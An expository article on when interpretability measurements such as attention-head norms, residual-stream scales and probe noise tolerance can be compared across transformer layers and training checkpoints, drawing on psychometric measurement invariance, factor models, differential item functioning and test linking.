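# When an interpretability measurement can be compared across layers, attention heads and training checkpoints

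## What is measured, on what, and why the scales differ

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of the work is measurement, in which a researcher computes a number for one part of a network and treats it as a sign of some property, such as how much information the part carries, how strongly it responds to an input, or how far the network depends on it. Usually the researcher then computes the same number for many parts, or for one part at many moments in training, and draws a conclusion from the pattern. That conclusion holds only if a given number means the same thing for every part or moment compared. Psychologists, who face the same problem when they compare test scores between groups of people, call this condition measurement invariance and distinguish several levels of it.

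A *unit* is the thing a researcher measures and compares. It can be a layer, an attention head, some other component, or a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment in training. The *construct* is the property the researcher wants to know about, which the measured number stands in for.

Attention heads are the components of a language model that carry information from one word to another. A natural measure of a head's activity is the norm, or length, of the vector it puts out, averaged over some text. Suppose a head in layer 20 scores 5 and a head in layer 2 scores 1. If vectors in layer 20 are typically ten times as long as vectors in layer 2, the head in layer 2 is more active relative to its layer. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a search for heads that a model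 could do without. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, a norm of 1.0 for a head's value vectors (the vectors it averages to form its output) can be the largest in layer 0 and the smallest in layer 27.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Every layer adds something to that vector. The running total is the *residual stream*, which Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, describe as a vector that each attention and MLP module reads from and adds back into. (They call the points where they read the stream "checkpoints", a different use of the word from the usual one.)

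Each layer has an attention block, which contains several heads, and an MLP block. For each token, a head spreads weights that sum to one over the tokens it can attend to and takes the weighted average of their value vectors. An output matrix then turns the heads' results into one vector, which the block adds to the stream. The MLP block handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream.

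Transformers also contain normalization steps, which rescale a vector to a standard size. The common version divides the vector by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average of its squared entries, and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor called a gain. For a vector with $d$ entries, the RMS is the norm divided by $\sqrt{d}$, so the two are proportional along the stream of any one model. The *activation scale* of a layer is the typical RMS of its activations.

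Much depends on where the designers put the normalization. A *pre-norm* model normalizes at the entrance to each block. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write one such layer as

$$\hat{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attention}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = \hat{h}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_\ell)),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream on entry to layer $\ell$. Older *post-norm* models normalize the sum, $\mathrm{Norm}(h + \mathrm{Block}(h))$, which resets the size of the stream after every block. Another arrangement normalizes both the input and the output of a block, $h + \mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{Block}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)))$. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, gave it the name in their title and count two open model families, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, among its users.

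A block in a pre-norm model normalizes the residual stream before using it, so the block's output depends on the stream's direction and hardly at all on its length. If the stream entering layer 20 is multiplied by ten, the block there produces the same output, but that output turns the stream by only about a tenth as much. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) makes this its central criticism of the design, arguing that an update can be far from zero and still be functionally weak. A vector's norm can therefore be a poor measure of its effect.

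### Why activations grow with depth

Nothing in a pre-norm model shortens the stream except a block that writes against it. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dimensional Analysis*, give the exact rule. Let $r$ be the RMS of a block's output divided by that of the stream, and $c$ the cosine of the angle between the two. Adding the output then multiplies the RMS of the stream by

$$\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}.$$

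Suppose every block writes a vector 0.3 times the size of the stream. If it writes at right angles to the stream, $c$ is zero and the stream grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.09}$, about 1.044. If it writes slightly along the stream, with $c = 0.2$, the factor is 1.1. A model with 32 layers makes 64 such additions, so the stream grows about 16-fold in the first case and about 450-fold in the second. For the stream to stay the same size, $c$ would have to average −0.15, so that each block partly erased what was already there. Figliolia and Millidge think this is unlikely to happen by itself, because a block takes the stream as its input and early in training its output tends to point the same way.

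Whether the residual stream grows slowly or exponentially with depth depends on whether the blocks' outputs grow along with it. At initialization they don't. Each block receives an input of standard size and returns an output of roughly standard size, so each adds about the same amount to the stream's squared length. *Transformers Get Stable* (Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues, 2024) derives from this that the variance of a pre-norm model's activations rises in proportion to the number of layers, so the RMS rises with the square root of that number. During training, Kim, Lee and colleagues saw the variance in a pre-norm model with 1.5 billion parameters go from nearly linear in depth to exponential.

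For the norm of the residual stream to grow exponentially with depth, later blocks must write larger vectors. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found signs of this in the weights of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI. The norms of the matrices through which its attention heads write grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. They guess that this happens because normalization makes it hard for a block to cancel an old feature exactly but easy to outweigh it with slightly larger new ones. Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step, works against such growth, and they did not know whether OpenAI had used it for this model.

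Growth differs a good deal between models. In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream's norm grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or nearly fivefold in total. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) reports growth factors of 4.3 for GPT-2 small, 4.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B over the layers analysed. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports an RMS in OLMo-2 1B of about 0.13 in early layers, 1.0 in late layers and 1.66 in the last. That difference is large enough to distort comparisons between layers of how much noise a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) can tolerate.

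Gemma's low figure is expected because the model normalizes block outputs. OLMo 2 also normalizes them, so its figure is unexpected. Output normalization fixes the size of a block's contribution only up to the learned gain, and designers typically exempt gains from weight decay, so the gains can grow freely. The stream's norm can also fall with depth, as Heimersheim and Turner found in some models from the research group EleutherAI. A recent design in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is meant to remove the growth by dividing the stream by the square root of the number of blocks so far. This keeps the RMS constant if the block outputs are equal in size and at right angles to one another. In practice, the model's early layers still have quite small norms because of how its designers initialize the gains. Researchers therefore have to measure each model's norm profile rather than infer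 it from the architecture.

A single number per layer also hides some variation. Heimersheim and Turner left the first token out of their averages because its norm rises sharply in the early layers and then follows a different curve from those of other tokens. In the models of *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), the variance of MLP outputs grows faster with depth than that of attention outputs. Reading activations after normalization does not put all layers on one scale either, because the gains then rescale them. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) examined these gains in 16 language models and found that their size depends on depth. In Llama 2 7B, the average gain at the input to the MLP block rises almost steadily from layer to layer.

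### Why scales change during training

Scale also changes between training checkpoints. Gradient updates tend to increase the norms of weight matrices, weight decay reduces them, and the norm at which the two balance depends on the learning rate. Without weight decay, the norms grow. In a 1.2-billion-parameter run in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), the norms of the attention matrices in all 32 layers rise as the learning rate warms up and fall as it decays.

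Activation scale also changes during training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) continued training from a checkpoint near the peak of activation scale under different settings. The median activation kept rising without weight decay, but with weight decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under a decaying one. Two checkpoints of one run can therefore differ in scale by nearly a fifth because of the optimizer's settings, regardless of what the model learned between them.

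Dividing by the typical activation adjusts for scale, but the result can then change because the typical activation changed. McClendon and colleagues study *massive activations*, a few coordinates in the residual stream that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. One common measure of them is the largest coordinate divided by the median. During training, this ratio can keep rising while the largest coordinate shrinks, because the median shrinks faster. A plot of the ratio would then show massive activations getting stronger, even though a plot of the largest coordinate at the same checkpoints would show them getting weaker.

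### Order, ratio and threshold

How much these differences in scale matter depends on what the researcher claims. In an *order* claim, the researcher ranks A above B. Within one layer, multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. Between layers, the ranking holds only if the same rule relates the construct to the score in each layer, or if the rules are similar enough not to reverse it. For example, 60 degrees Fahrenheit is colder than 20 degrees Celsius, even though 60 is the larger number.

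A *difference* claim, such as that a property increased more between layers 2 and 3 than between layers 20 and 21, requires steps of equal size in both places. A *ratio* claim, such as that A has twice as much as B, also requires a zero that means "none". Norms have such a zero, because a head with norm zero contributes nothing. Accuracies do not, because a classifier that guesses between two answers is right half the time. An accuracy of 90% is therefore 1.5 times 60%, but four times as far above guessing. In the terms of Kim, Kawano and colleagues, a ratio of two norms from the same layer is dimensionless, meaning that rescaling the layer's activations leaves it unchanged. Rescaling can change a ratio of raw norms from two layers whenever the two scales can change separately.

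In a *threshold* claim, A counts as something and B does not. The claim requires only that the cutoff correspond to the same amount of the construct in every unit, but fixed cutoffs easily fail this requirement. A 2024 paper by Sun and colleagues originally defined a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. McClendon and colleagues note that these cutoffs do not carry over to smaller models, which show the same pattern at lower values. A census using the original rule would find massive activations in large models and none in small ones, and the difference would come from the rule.

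### Shared and per-unit calibration

The two broad ways to set a scale, cutoff or other parameter are *shared calibration*, which uses the same setting for all units, and *per-unit calibration*, which fits it separately to each. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried both on attention heads. Their per-layer version divides a head's average output norm by the mean for all heads in its layer, so a cutoff of 0.1 picks out heads below a tenth of their layer's mean.

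Here is a small invented case with three heads in each of two layers.

| Head | Norm, layer 2 | Norm, layer 20 | Divided by layer mean, layer 2 | Divided by layer mean, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 1.0 | 10 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Middle | 0.9 | 9 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Weakest | 0.1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If a head counts as inactive when its norm is below 1.5, every head in layer 2 and one head in layer 20 are inactive. Dividing each norm by its layer's mean makes the values in the two layers identical, and a cutoff of 0.2 then flags only the weakest head in each. Which result is right depends on whether the heads in layer 20 have ten times the effect or only write into a residual stream with ten times the norm, and neither calculation can determine that.

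If every head in layer 2 becomes a hundred times weaker, the norms fall to 0.01, 0.009 and 0.001. The layer mean falls by the same factor, so the ratios are still 1.50, 1.35 and 0.15. The per-layer rule therefore still counts two active heads and one inactive one, even though all three norms are now close to zero. The raw norms do show the collapse, although all three were already below the cutoff of 1.5. Dividing by the layer mean removes any factor shared by the heads of a layer, whether it reflects a real difference between layers or an accident of scale.

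Dividing by a quantity from outside the group of heads, such as the norm of the residual stream, avoids this problem. If the stream has norm 20 in layer 2 and 200 in layer 20, each layer's strongest head writes a vector with 5% of the stream's norm, and after the collapse the one in layer 2 writes 0.05%. This comparison requires the norm of the vector the head adds to the stream, after the output matrix. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measure the norm before that matrix, where the scale is partly arbitrary. Doubling the matrix that produces a head's value vectors and halving the matching part of the output matrix doubles the measured norm without changing the function the model computes. Weight decay discourages large imbalances between the two matrices but does not determine their relative scale.

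Csordás and colleagues measured the outputs of whole blocks in Llama 3.1 70B relative to the residual stream. The stream grows rapidly with depth, while block outputs grow more slowly. Relative to the stream, contributions hold fairly steady through the first half of the network and then drop sharply near the middle, most of all for attention. A late block's output can therefore have a larger raw norm than an early block's but be smaller relative to the stream. Relative contributions seem to grow again in the last few layers.

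## How psychometrics tests whether two groups' scores are comparable

Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement, has a standard way to check whether a score means the same thing in two groups of people. Researchers write down a model of how the construct being measured produces the score, fit it in both groups, and see which parameters differ.

In the Aggression Questionnaire, people rate a few dozen statements, such as "If somebody hits me, I hit back," on a five-point scale from extremely uncharacteristic of them to extremely characteristic. Gordon, Wang and colleagues, in *Identifying and Minimizing Measurement Invariance among Intersectional Groups*, use this statement to show how a comparison can go wrong. Members of one group may regard hitting back as a sign of a disorder, and members of another as reasonable self-defense. Some people will also misreport their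 behavior, claiming to hit back where others see it as strength or denying it where others see it as weakness. If group B then scores higher than group A, its members may be more aggressive, or they may be equally aggressive but readier to agree with that statement.

Psychologists often don't test for measurement invariance. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Hussey and Hughes of 15 widely used measures in social and personality psychology. Nearly all had good internal consistency, meaning that a person's answers to different items tend to agree, but only one had good evidence of measurement invariance. A measure can be internally consistent within each group even if the two groups use its items differently.

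### The definition and the factor model

The usual definition comes from Mellenbergh (1989), and Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, built a theory on it:

$$F(x \mid \eta, g) = F(x \mid \eta).$$

Here $x$ is a person's score, $\eta$ (eta) is the person's level of the construct, $g$ is the group, and $F$ is the probability distribution of the score. Once a psychologist knows how aggressive someone is, learning the person's group should not change the predicted score or the uncertainty around it. The groups may still differ in how aggressive they are, because invariance makes scores comparable without making them equal (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023, *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*). Invariance also holds only for a particular grouping. Meredith points out that a test may be invariant between men and women but not once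 the researcher also divides the same people by age.

Nobody observes $\eta$, so nobody can check the definition directly. The factor model gets around this with several items and the assumption that each depends on the construct in a straight line:

$$x_{ij} = \tau_j + \lambda_j \eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

- $x_{ij}$ is the score of person $i$ on item $j$.
- $\tau_j$ (tau), the *intercept*, is the expected score of a person whose construct level is zero.
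- $\lambda_j$ (lambda), the *loading*, is the number of points by which the item's score rises for each one-unit rise in the construct.
- $\eta_i$ is the construct level of person $i$.
- $\varepsilon_{ij}$ (epsilon), the *error*, is everything else that affects the answer, such as mood or a misreading. It averages zero.

Each group can have its own intercepts, loadings and error variances, and the test is whether these are the same across groups. Even if they are, $\eta$ is a statistical quantity that may not be the construct the researcher had in mind. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, warn that researchers often confuse the two. If every item on an aggression questionnaire reflects people's willingness to admit to aggression, the model can be perfectly invariant even though $\eta$ measures that willingness instead of aggression.

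In this example, three items each have a loading of 1 and an intercept of 0, and every member of two groups has a construct level of 2. Without the error terms, each item scores 2 and each member's total is 6. The table shows the effects of different changes in group B.

| Case | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Group B, intercept of item 3 higher by 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
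| Group B, loading of item 3 equal to 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7.0 |
| Group B, construct level really 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

The higher intercept adds 0.9 to the score at every level of the construct. The higher loading adds half the construct level, so the false gap it creates is 0 at level 0, 1 at level 2 and 2 at level 4. The higher loading would make aggressive people in group B look much more aggressive than equally aggressive people in group A, but it would not change the scores of the mildest people.

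Two of the totals are 6.9, but group B is more aggressive than group A in only one of those cases. A psychologist can distinguish the cases using the item scores but not the totals, because a real difference in the construct moves all three items and a quirk of item 3 moves only that item. This is why the method needs several items. Even with several, it would miss a 0.3 increase in all three of group B's intercepts, perhaps caused by a translator making every statement milder, because the item scores would be 2.3, 2.3 and 2.3, exactly as if group B were more aggressive.

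### Why separate standardization doesn't help

Standardizing each group separately removes every difference between the groups' means, whether real or false. The psychologist subtracts the group's own mean from every score and divides by the group's own standard deviation, so both groups end up with a mean of zero. The false difference of 0.9 disappears, but so does the real difference of 0.9. The psychologist can still see how a person ranks within a group, but a standardized score of 1 in either group shows only that the person is one standard deviation above their own group's average.

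Differences in spread disappear too, which affects more than comparisons of means. Suppose that in both groups each extra unit of aggression goes with two more disciplinary reports, and that the standard deviation of aggression is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. A one-standard-deviation increase in aggression then goes with two more reports in group A and four in group B, although the relation per unit is the same in both.

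Meredith's example used 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men aged about 53. He standardized the scores with the grand means and the pooled variances of both groups, which puts the tests on a convenient scale and keeps the differences between the sexes. A model that attributed all those differences to the three underlying abilities, and required equal error variances, fitted poorly ($p = 0.002$). He got a fully satisfactory fit only by letting several tests have a sex difference that the abilities didn't explain. One was a test of general information, where Meredith thought the men's longer education was almost surely the reason.

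He also merged the sexes into one sample. When he ignored sex, a basic three-factor model did not fit well ($p = 0.020$). Adding a fourth factor improved the fit, but that factor could not be interpreted without knowing that it represented sex. The three-factor model fitted better ($p = 0.076$) when he first subtracted each sex's own mean, but this also removed every mean difference between the sexes that a researcher might want to study.

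### The ladder of invariance

Psychologists distinguish four levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one below.

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What a researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which construct | Nothing numerical |
| Metric (or weak) | Also the loadings | Unstandardized associations with other variables, and differences between people within a group |
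| Scalar (or strong) | Also the intercepts | Also the groups' means on the construct |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Also how often people at a given construct level pass a cutoff on the observed score |

*Configural* invariance means that the questionnaire has the same structure in both groups. It fails if, for example, the items measure aggression as a single construct in group A but measure physical and verbal aggression separately in group B. Even when it holds, the units may differ between the groups.

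*Metric* invariance means that the construct has the same unit in both groups. A one-point difference on an item then stands for the same difference in aggression in either group, so a researcher can ask whether aggression rises faster with age in one group than in the other. The item intercepts may still differ between groups under metric invariance. In the example, the higher intercept on item 3 was enough to produce a false difference of 0.9.

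*Scalar* invariance also gives the construct the same zero point in both groups, so their means can be compared. That zero is still arbitrary, because the model fits equally well if the researcher moves it and adjusts the intercepts to match. A researcher can conclude that group B is 0.3 units more aggressive than group A, but not that it is 15% more aggressive, because a ratio claim needs a true zero, which no level of invariance provides.

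*Strict* invariance matters when someone uses observed scores to make decisions about individuals. Suppose a school refers every pupil with a total above 8, and pupils at construct level 2 have an expected total of 6 in both groups. If errors in the total are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 2 in group B, the school refers about 2% of these pupils in group A and 16% in group B. Meredith therefore considers strict invariance essential for anyone who uses tests in practice, for instance to select employees.

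Psychologists disagree about whether researchers who only compare means need strict invariance, which requires each item's error variance to be equal across groups. Leitgöb and colleagues say that it has no direct consequences for such comparisons, and that most applied studies don't test for it. Wu and colleagues consider it necessary. They cite work showing that unequal error variances are harmless noise only if the errors on different items are unrelated once the construct is accounted for. If the errors share another cause, such as reading ability, the unequal variances can be a sign of bias.

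In practice, researchers have neglected to test whether the intercepts are equal. Wu and colleagues cite a 2000 review by Vandenberg and Lance, in which 99% of the invariance studies tested the loadings and only 12% tested the intercepts. A study that tests only the loadings can't justify comparing the groups' means. Exact equality at every step is rare in survey data, and psychologists have developed looser standards, such as partial and approximate invariance.

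### How researchers test each step

The researcher fits the factor model to both groups at once and adds the requirements in order. The first model requires only the same structure in both groups, the second adds equal loadings, the third adds equal intercepts, and the fourth adds equal error variances. The models are *nested*, meaning that each is a special case of the one before it, so each fits the data no better than the one before. The researcher checks how much worse each model fits and stops adding requirements when the fit worsens too much.

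The classical measure of the loss is the rise in a statistic called chi-square ($\chi^2$), which is roughly the sample size times the discrepancy between the model and the data. If the added equalities are true, the rise follows a known distribution, so the researcher can calculate whether it is larger than chance would produce. But the rise also depends on sample size. When Wu and colleagues required equal loadings for mathematics tests taken by 1,554 students in the United States and New Zealand, chi-square rose by 11.26, just above the limit of 11.07. With half as many students and the same discrepancy, it would have risen by about 5.6, and the equal loadings would have passed. In a large enough sample, almost any pair of groups fails, because no two groups are exactly alike.

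Many researchers therefore use the *comparative fit index* (CFI), which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's misfit to that of a baseline model in which the items are unrelated. A perfect fit scores 1. A common rule is to accept a step if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01. Another index, the *root mean square error of approximation* (RMSEA), measures misfit per degree of freedom, and a common rule is that it should rise by less than 0.01.

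These cutoffs are conventions based on simulations. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data with a known lack of invariance. The indices depended much less on sample size than chi-square did and were better at detecting the lack of invariance. But the general cutoff that seemed to work well for the change in CFI was 0.002, a fifth of the usual one. *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences* reviews the literature on the usual cutoffs and concludes that they do not carry over well from one situation to another.

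Another weakness is that each step after the configural model measures only how much worse the fit has become. A researcher can therefore start with a badly wrong configural model and pass every later step without noticing the error. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that researchers have been careless about testing this first model, and that many deficient studies have accumulated as a result.

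A fit statistic also doesn't give the size of a bias in meaningful units. Braeken and van Laar show this in *Assessing the Measurement Equivalence of a set of Items*, using three passages that children read aloud and were scored on by the number of words they read correctly in a minute. They compared items within one group of children, not between groups, but the statistics are the same. A chi-square test firmly rejected equal loadings for the three passages. But the loadings differed from their average by only about 4%, and requiring them to be equal left the estimated average score at 67.8 words a minute. Requiring equal intercepts as well changed it only to 67.4. Depending on the fit index and the rule of thumb, a researcher could have called the passages equivalent or not.

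### Mathematics scores in seven countries

Wu and colleagues applied the ladder to eighth-grade mathematics scores from the 1999 round of TIMSS, an international study of school mathematics and science. They compared every pair of countries among Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States, Japan, Korea and Taiwan, which made 21 pairs with between 945 and 1,887 students each. The construct was mathematics proficiency, and the five "items" were scores on fractions and number sense, measurement, geometry, algebra and data representation.

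They grouped the countries by culture into four English-speaking and three East Asian countries. Nine pairs were within a group and 12 were between groups. The table shows how many pairs passed each step under the researchers' preferred rules (an RMSEA of at most 0.05 for the first step, and the CFI rule after that), and how many would have passed a chi-square test.

| Step | Pairs within a set | Pairs across sets | All pairs by chi-square |
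|---|---|---|---|
| Same structure | 9 of 9 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 21 |
| Equal loadings | 9 of 9 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 21 |
| Equal intercepts | 7 of 9 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 21 |

By the preferred rules, 19 of the 21 pairs of countries have equal loadings, but only seven of those 19 also have equal intercepts. Testing only the loadings would have made nearly all the countries seem comparable. No pair with one country from each set met the condition for comparing average proficiency.

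Whether a pair passes depends heavily on the rule. At the last step, no pair passed the chi-square test, but 19 of the 21 would have passed under an older rule that accepts a model if its CFI is at least 0.90. Of the 19 pairs that passed the test of equal loadings, 12 had a CFI drop of 0.01 in Wu and colleagues' rounded figures, so many of them could have failed under a somewhat stricter cutoff.

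Some pairs, however, failed the last step by a wide margin. Between the United States and Korea, the CFI fell by 0.10, ten times the allowance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the test was consistently biased against one country in each such pair. But unequal intercepts alone show only that students with the same overall proficiency have different profiles. Students in one country might do better in algebra, for example, and those in the other in data representation. This could happen if the two countries' schools teach the topics in a different order. The country that the total score favors then depends on how many questions the test has on each topic.

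### Differential item functioning

Psychologists who study this problem one item at a time call it *differential item functioning* (DIF). An item shows DIF if people at the same level of the construct but in different groups have different expected scores on it. Cole and Lacey (2023), in *Algorithms for Measurement Invariance Testing*, trace the terms "measurement invariance" and "DIF" to separate traditions. Researchers who work with factor models usually test whether a whole set of items is invariant, while those who work with item response theory, a family of models for test questions, usually try to identify the individual items that are not invariant.

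Cole and Lacey illustrate DIF with a 2021 study by Schiltz and Magnus of 198 autistic children, whose parents filled in a questionnaire about anxiety. Parents of children with more social difficulties were less likely to agree that the child "feels shy with people he/she does not know well", whatever the child's level of social anxiety. Answers to that item partly reflected how the child dealt with people in general, so the item would have biased a comparison of social anxiety between children with more and fewer social difficulties.

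A difference in intercepts produces *uniform* DIF, where one group scores higher at every level of the construct, while a difference in loadings produces *nonuniform* DIF, where the gap depends on the level. Cole and Lacey illustrate nonuniform DIF with a study of responsive parenting that counts how often parents drive their children to school. The count may rise with responsiveness in the suburbs but hardly rise in a city, where responsive parents may walk or take the bus with their children.

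If both the intercept and the loading differ between groups, the direction of the bias can depend on proficiency. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an item has an intercept of 2 and a loading of 1 for American students, and an intercept of 4 and a loading of 0.5 for Japanese students. Below a proficiency of 4, Japanese students score higher than equally proficient Americans, and above it they score lower. A score of 5 corresponds to a proficiency of 3 for an American and 2 for a Japanese student, so ranking students from the two groups by score can place a less proficient student above a more proficient one.

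For questions with a yes or no answer, the straight line of the factor model applies to the log-odds of a yes, and the probability follows from the logistic function:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\tau + \lambda\eta)}}.$$

A bias that is constant on the log-odds scale therefore varies in size when measured in percentage points. If the loading is 1 in both groups and the intercept is −2 in group A and −1.1 in group B, the intercepts differ by 0.9, as before. At construct level 2, the probability of a yes is 50% in group A and 71% in group B. At level 4, it is 88% in group A and 95% in group B. The gap shrinks from 21 points to 7 because the probability curve flattens as it approaches 100%.

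Cole and Lacey use the word *impact* for a real difference between the groups in the construct. To separate DIF from impact, a researcher needs at least one *anchor*, an item that behaves the same way in both groups. The choice of anchor can change which items appear to have DIF. In the example with three items, suppose the average scores are 2, 2 and 2 in group A and 2, 2 and 2.9 in group B. If items 1 and 2 are the anchors, group B's construct level is 2, the same as group A's, and item 3 is too high by 0.9. If item 3 is the anchor, group B's level is 2.9 and items 1 and 2 are too low by 0.9. Braeken and van Laar don't rely on a single anchor and instead require the loadings to average 1 and the intercepts to average 0. Their rule gives group B a level of 2.3, with items 1 and 2 too low by 0.3 and item 3 too high by 0.6.

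All three solutions reproduce the scores exactly, so no test of fit can choose between them. Most people would prefer the first because it has only one odd item. This assumes that bias is rare, which is reasonable for a carefully written test but much less so for a bad translation. Choosing between the solutions requires information from outside the scores, such as interviews about how people understood each statement.

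### Measuring the same people twice

The ladder also applies when psychologists measure the same people on two occasions, with the occasions taking the place of the groups. Comparing a person's level before and after requires the same loadings and intercepts both times. People bring the same quirks to an item each time they answer it, so models for repeated measurement, unlike models for separate groups, usually let an item's error on one occasion correlate with its error on the next.

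In a 1976 paper on evaluating programs to improve organizations, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three kinds of change. *Alpha change* is a change in the level of the construct, measured on a fixed scale. *Beta change* is a change in how people use the scale, so that a rating of 5 now stands for a different amount. *Gamma change* is a change in what people take the construct to be. In the factor model, alpha change is a change in $\eta$ while the other parameters stay the same. Beta change appears in the intercepts or loadings, and gamma change usually appears as a failure of configural invariance.

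Later researchers, especially in medicine, call the last two *response shift*. A patient who has lived with severe pain for a year may rate pain a 5 that they would once have rated an 8. The patient may also come to judge quality of life more by friendships and less by mobility. Either shift can make the ratings improve while the illness stays the same.

The factor model shows how the pieces add up. If an item's parameters are $\tau_1$ and $\lambda_1$ on the first occasion and $\tau_2$ and $\lambda_2$ on the second, its average score changes by

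$$(\tau_2 - \tau_1) + \lambda_1(\eta_2 - \eta_1) + (\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\,\eta_2,$$

where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the average construct levels. The middle term is the true change and the other two are response shift. Suppose managers take a course on listening. Their skill rises from 2 to 3, but they now hold themselves to a higher standard, which lowers the intercept of one item by 1.5. The loading stays at 1. Their average rating on that item falls by 0.5, although they have improved by 1. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a method that separates the two kinds of change in this way, so that a study can yield useful information even though its measurements are not invariant.

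The method still needs anchors. If the course had raised the managers' standards equally on every item, the drop of 1.5 would look like a loss of skill, just as an equal bias on all items looks like a real difference between groups. One response is to ask people after the course to rate their earlier skill by their new standards. If a manager gave a 5 before the course and a 4 after it, but now thinks the earlier rating should have been a 3, the original ratings show a loss of one point and the corrected ratings show a gain of one. But the correction relies on memory, and people who took the course may want to believe it helped.

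Comparisons can also fail when researchers ask people the same questions many times, for example several times a day by phone. Researchers may use the answers to study both how a person's mood varies from moment to moment and how people's usual moods differ. *Assessing and accounting for measurement in intensive longitudinal studies* notes that the construct that differs between people need not be the average of the one that varies within a person. Items that rise and fall together within a person may not go together when researchers compare people. If the items do go together in both cases, they have *cross-level invariance*. Without it, researchers can't treat a factor that describes differences between people as their average momentary mood.

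### Linking tests across school grades

Children's growth in mathematics is harder to measure than a change in mood because no single test is useful for both third graders and eighth graders. If each grade takes its own test and the psychometrician sets each grade's average to zero, the scores don't show growth between grades, just as standardizing two groups separately removes the difference between their averages.

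The usual solution is to include some of the same questions in the tests for neighboring grades and use them as anchors. In the simplest item response model, the log-odds that a pupil answers a question correctly equal the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. The psychometrician first fits the model to each grade separately, setting each grade's average ability to zero. Here are invented difficulties for four questions that both grades answered.

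| Common question | Difficulty on the grade 3 scale | Difficulty on the grade 4 scale | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Subtraction | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Multiplication | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Fractions | 1.9 | −0.1 | 2.0 |

The first three questions are the same in both grades, so their difficulties drop by 1.0 only because the zero of the grade 4 scale is 1.0 higher. The average fourth grader is therefore 1.0 ahead of the average third grader, and adding 1.0 to every grade 4 ability puts both grades on one scale. If the units also differ, the psychometrician has to multiply one of the scales by a constant, such as the ratio of the standard deviations of the common questions' difficulties.

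The fractions question drops by 2.0, perhaps because the school teaches fractions in grade 4. Including it raises the average drop, and so the estimate of growth, from 1.0 to 1.25. The question shows DIF between the grades, so a psychometrician who wants stable anchors would exclude it. But the pupils have really learned fractions, and a measure of growth that leaves out what the school taught that year will be too low. The right choice depends on whether "mathematics" means the skills common to both grades or everything on the curriculum. The further apart the grades are, the less their curricula overlap, and the more the comparison resembles gamma change.

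To compare grade 3 with grade 8, a psychometrician must chain five such links. Random errors in the links partly cancel. If each link has a standard error of 0.05 and the errors are independent, the chain's standard error is about 0.11. Errors in the same direction add up in full, so if every link overstates growth by 0.05, the chain overstates it by 0.25. Grades 3 and 8 can therefore fail to be comparable even when each pair of neighboring grades looks almost perfectly comparable.

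## The noise a probe tolerates, across layers and checkpoints

A researcher can test whether a layer carries some piece of information by training a probe to predict it from the layer's activations. For easy properties, the probe's accuracy is soon close to its maximum in nearly every layer, so it no longer distinguishes them. Orion Reblitz-Richardson therefore proposed measuring how much random noise a probe can tolerate before it fails. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, the 2026 study that supplied the OLMo-2 1B activation scales given earlier, probes on late layers tolerated far more noise than probes on early ones. A later control showed that most of the difference came from the size of the activations.

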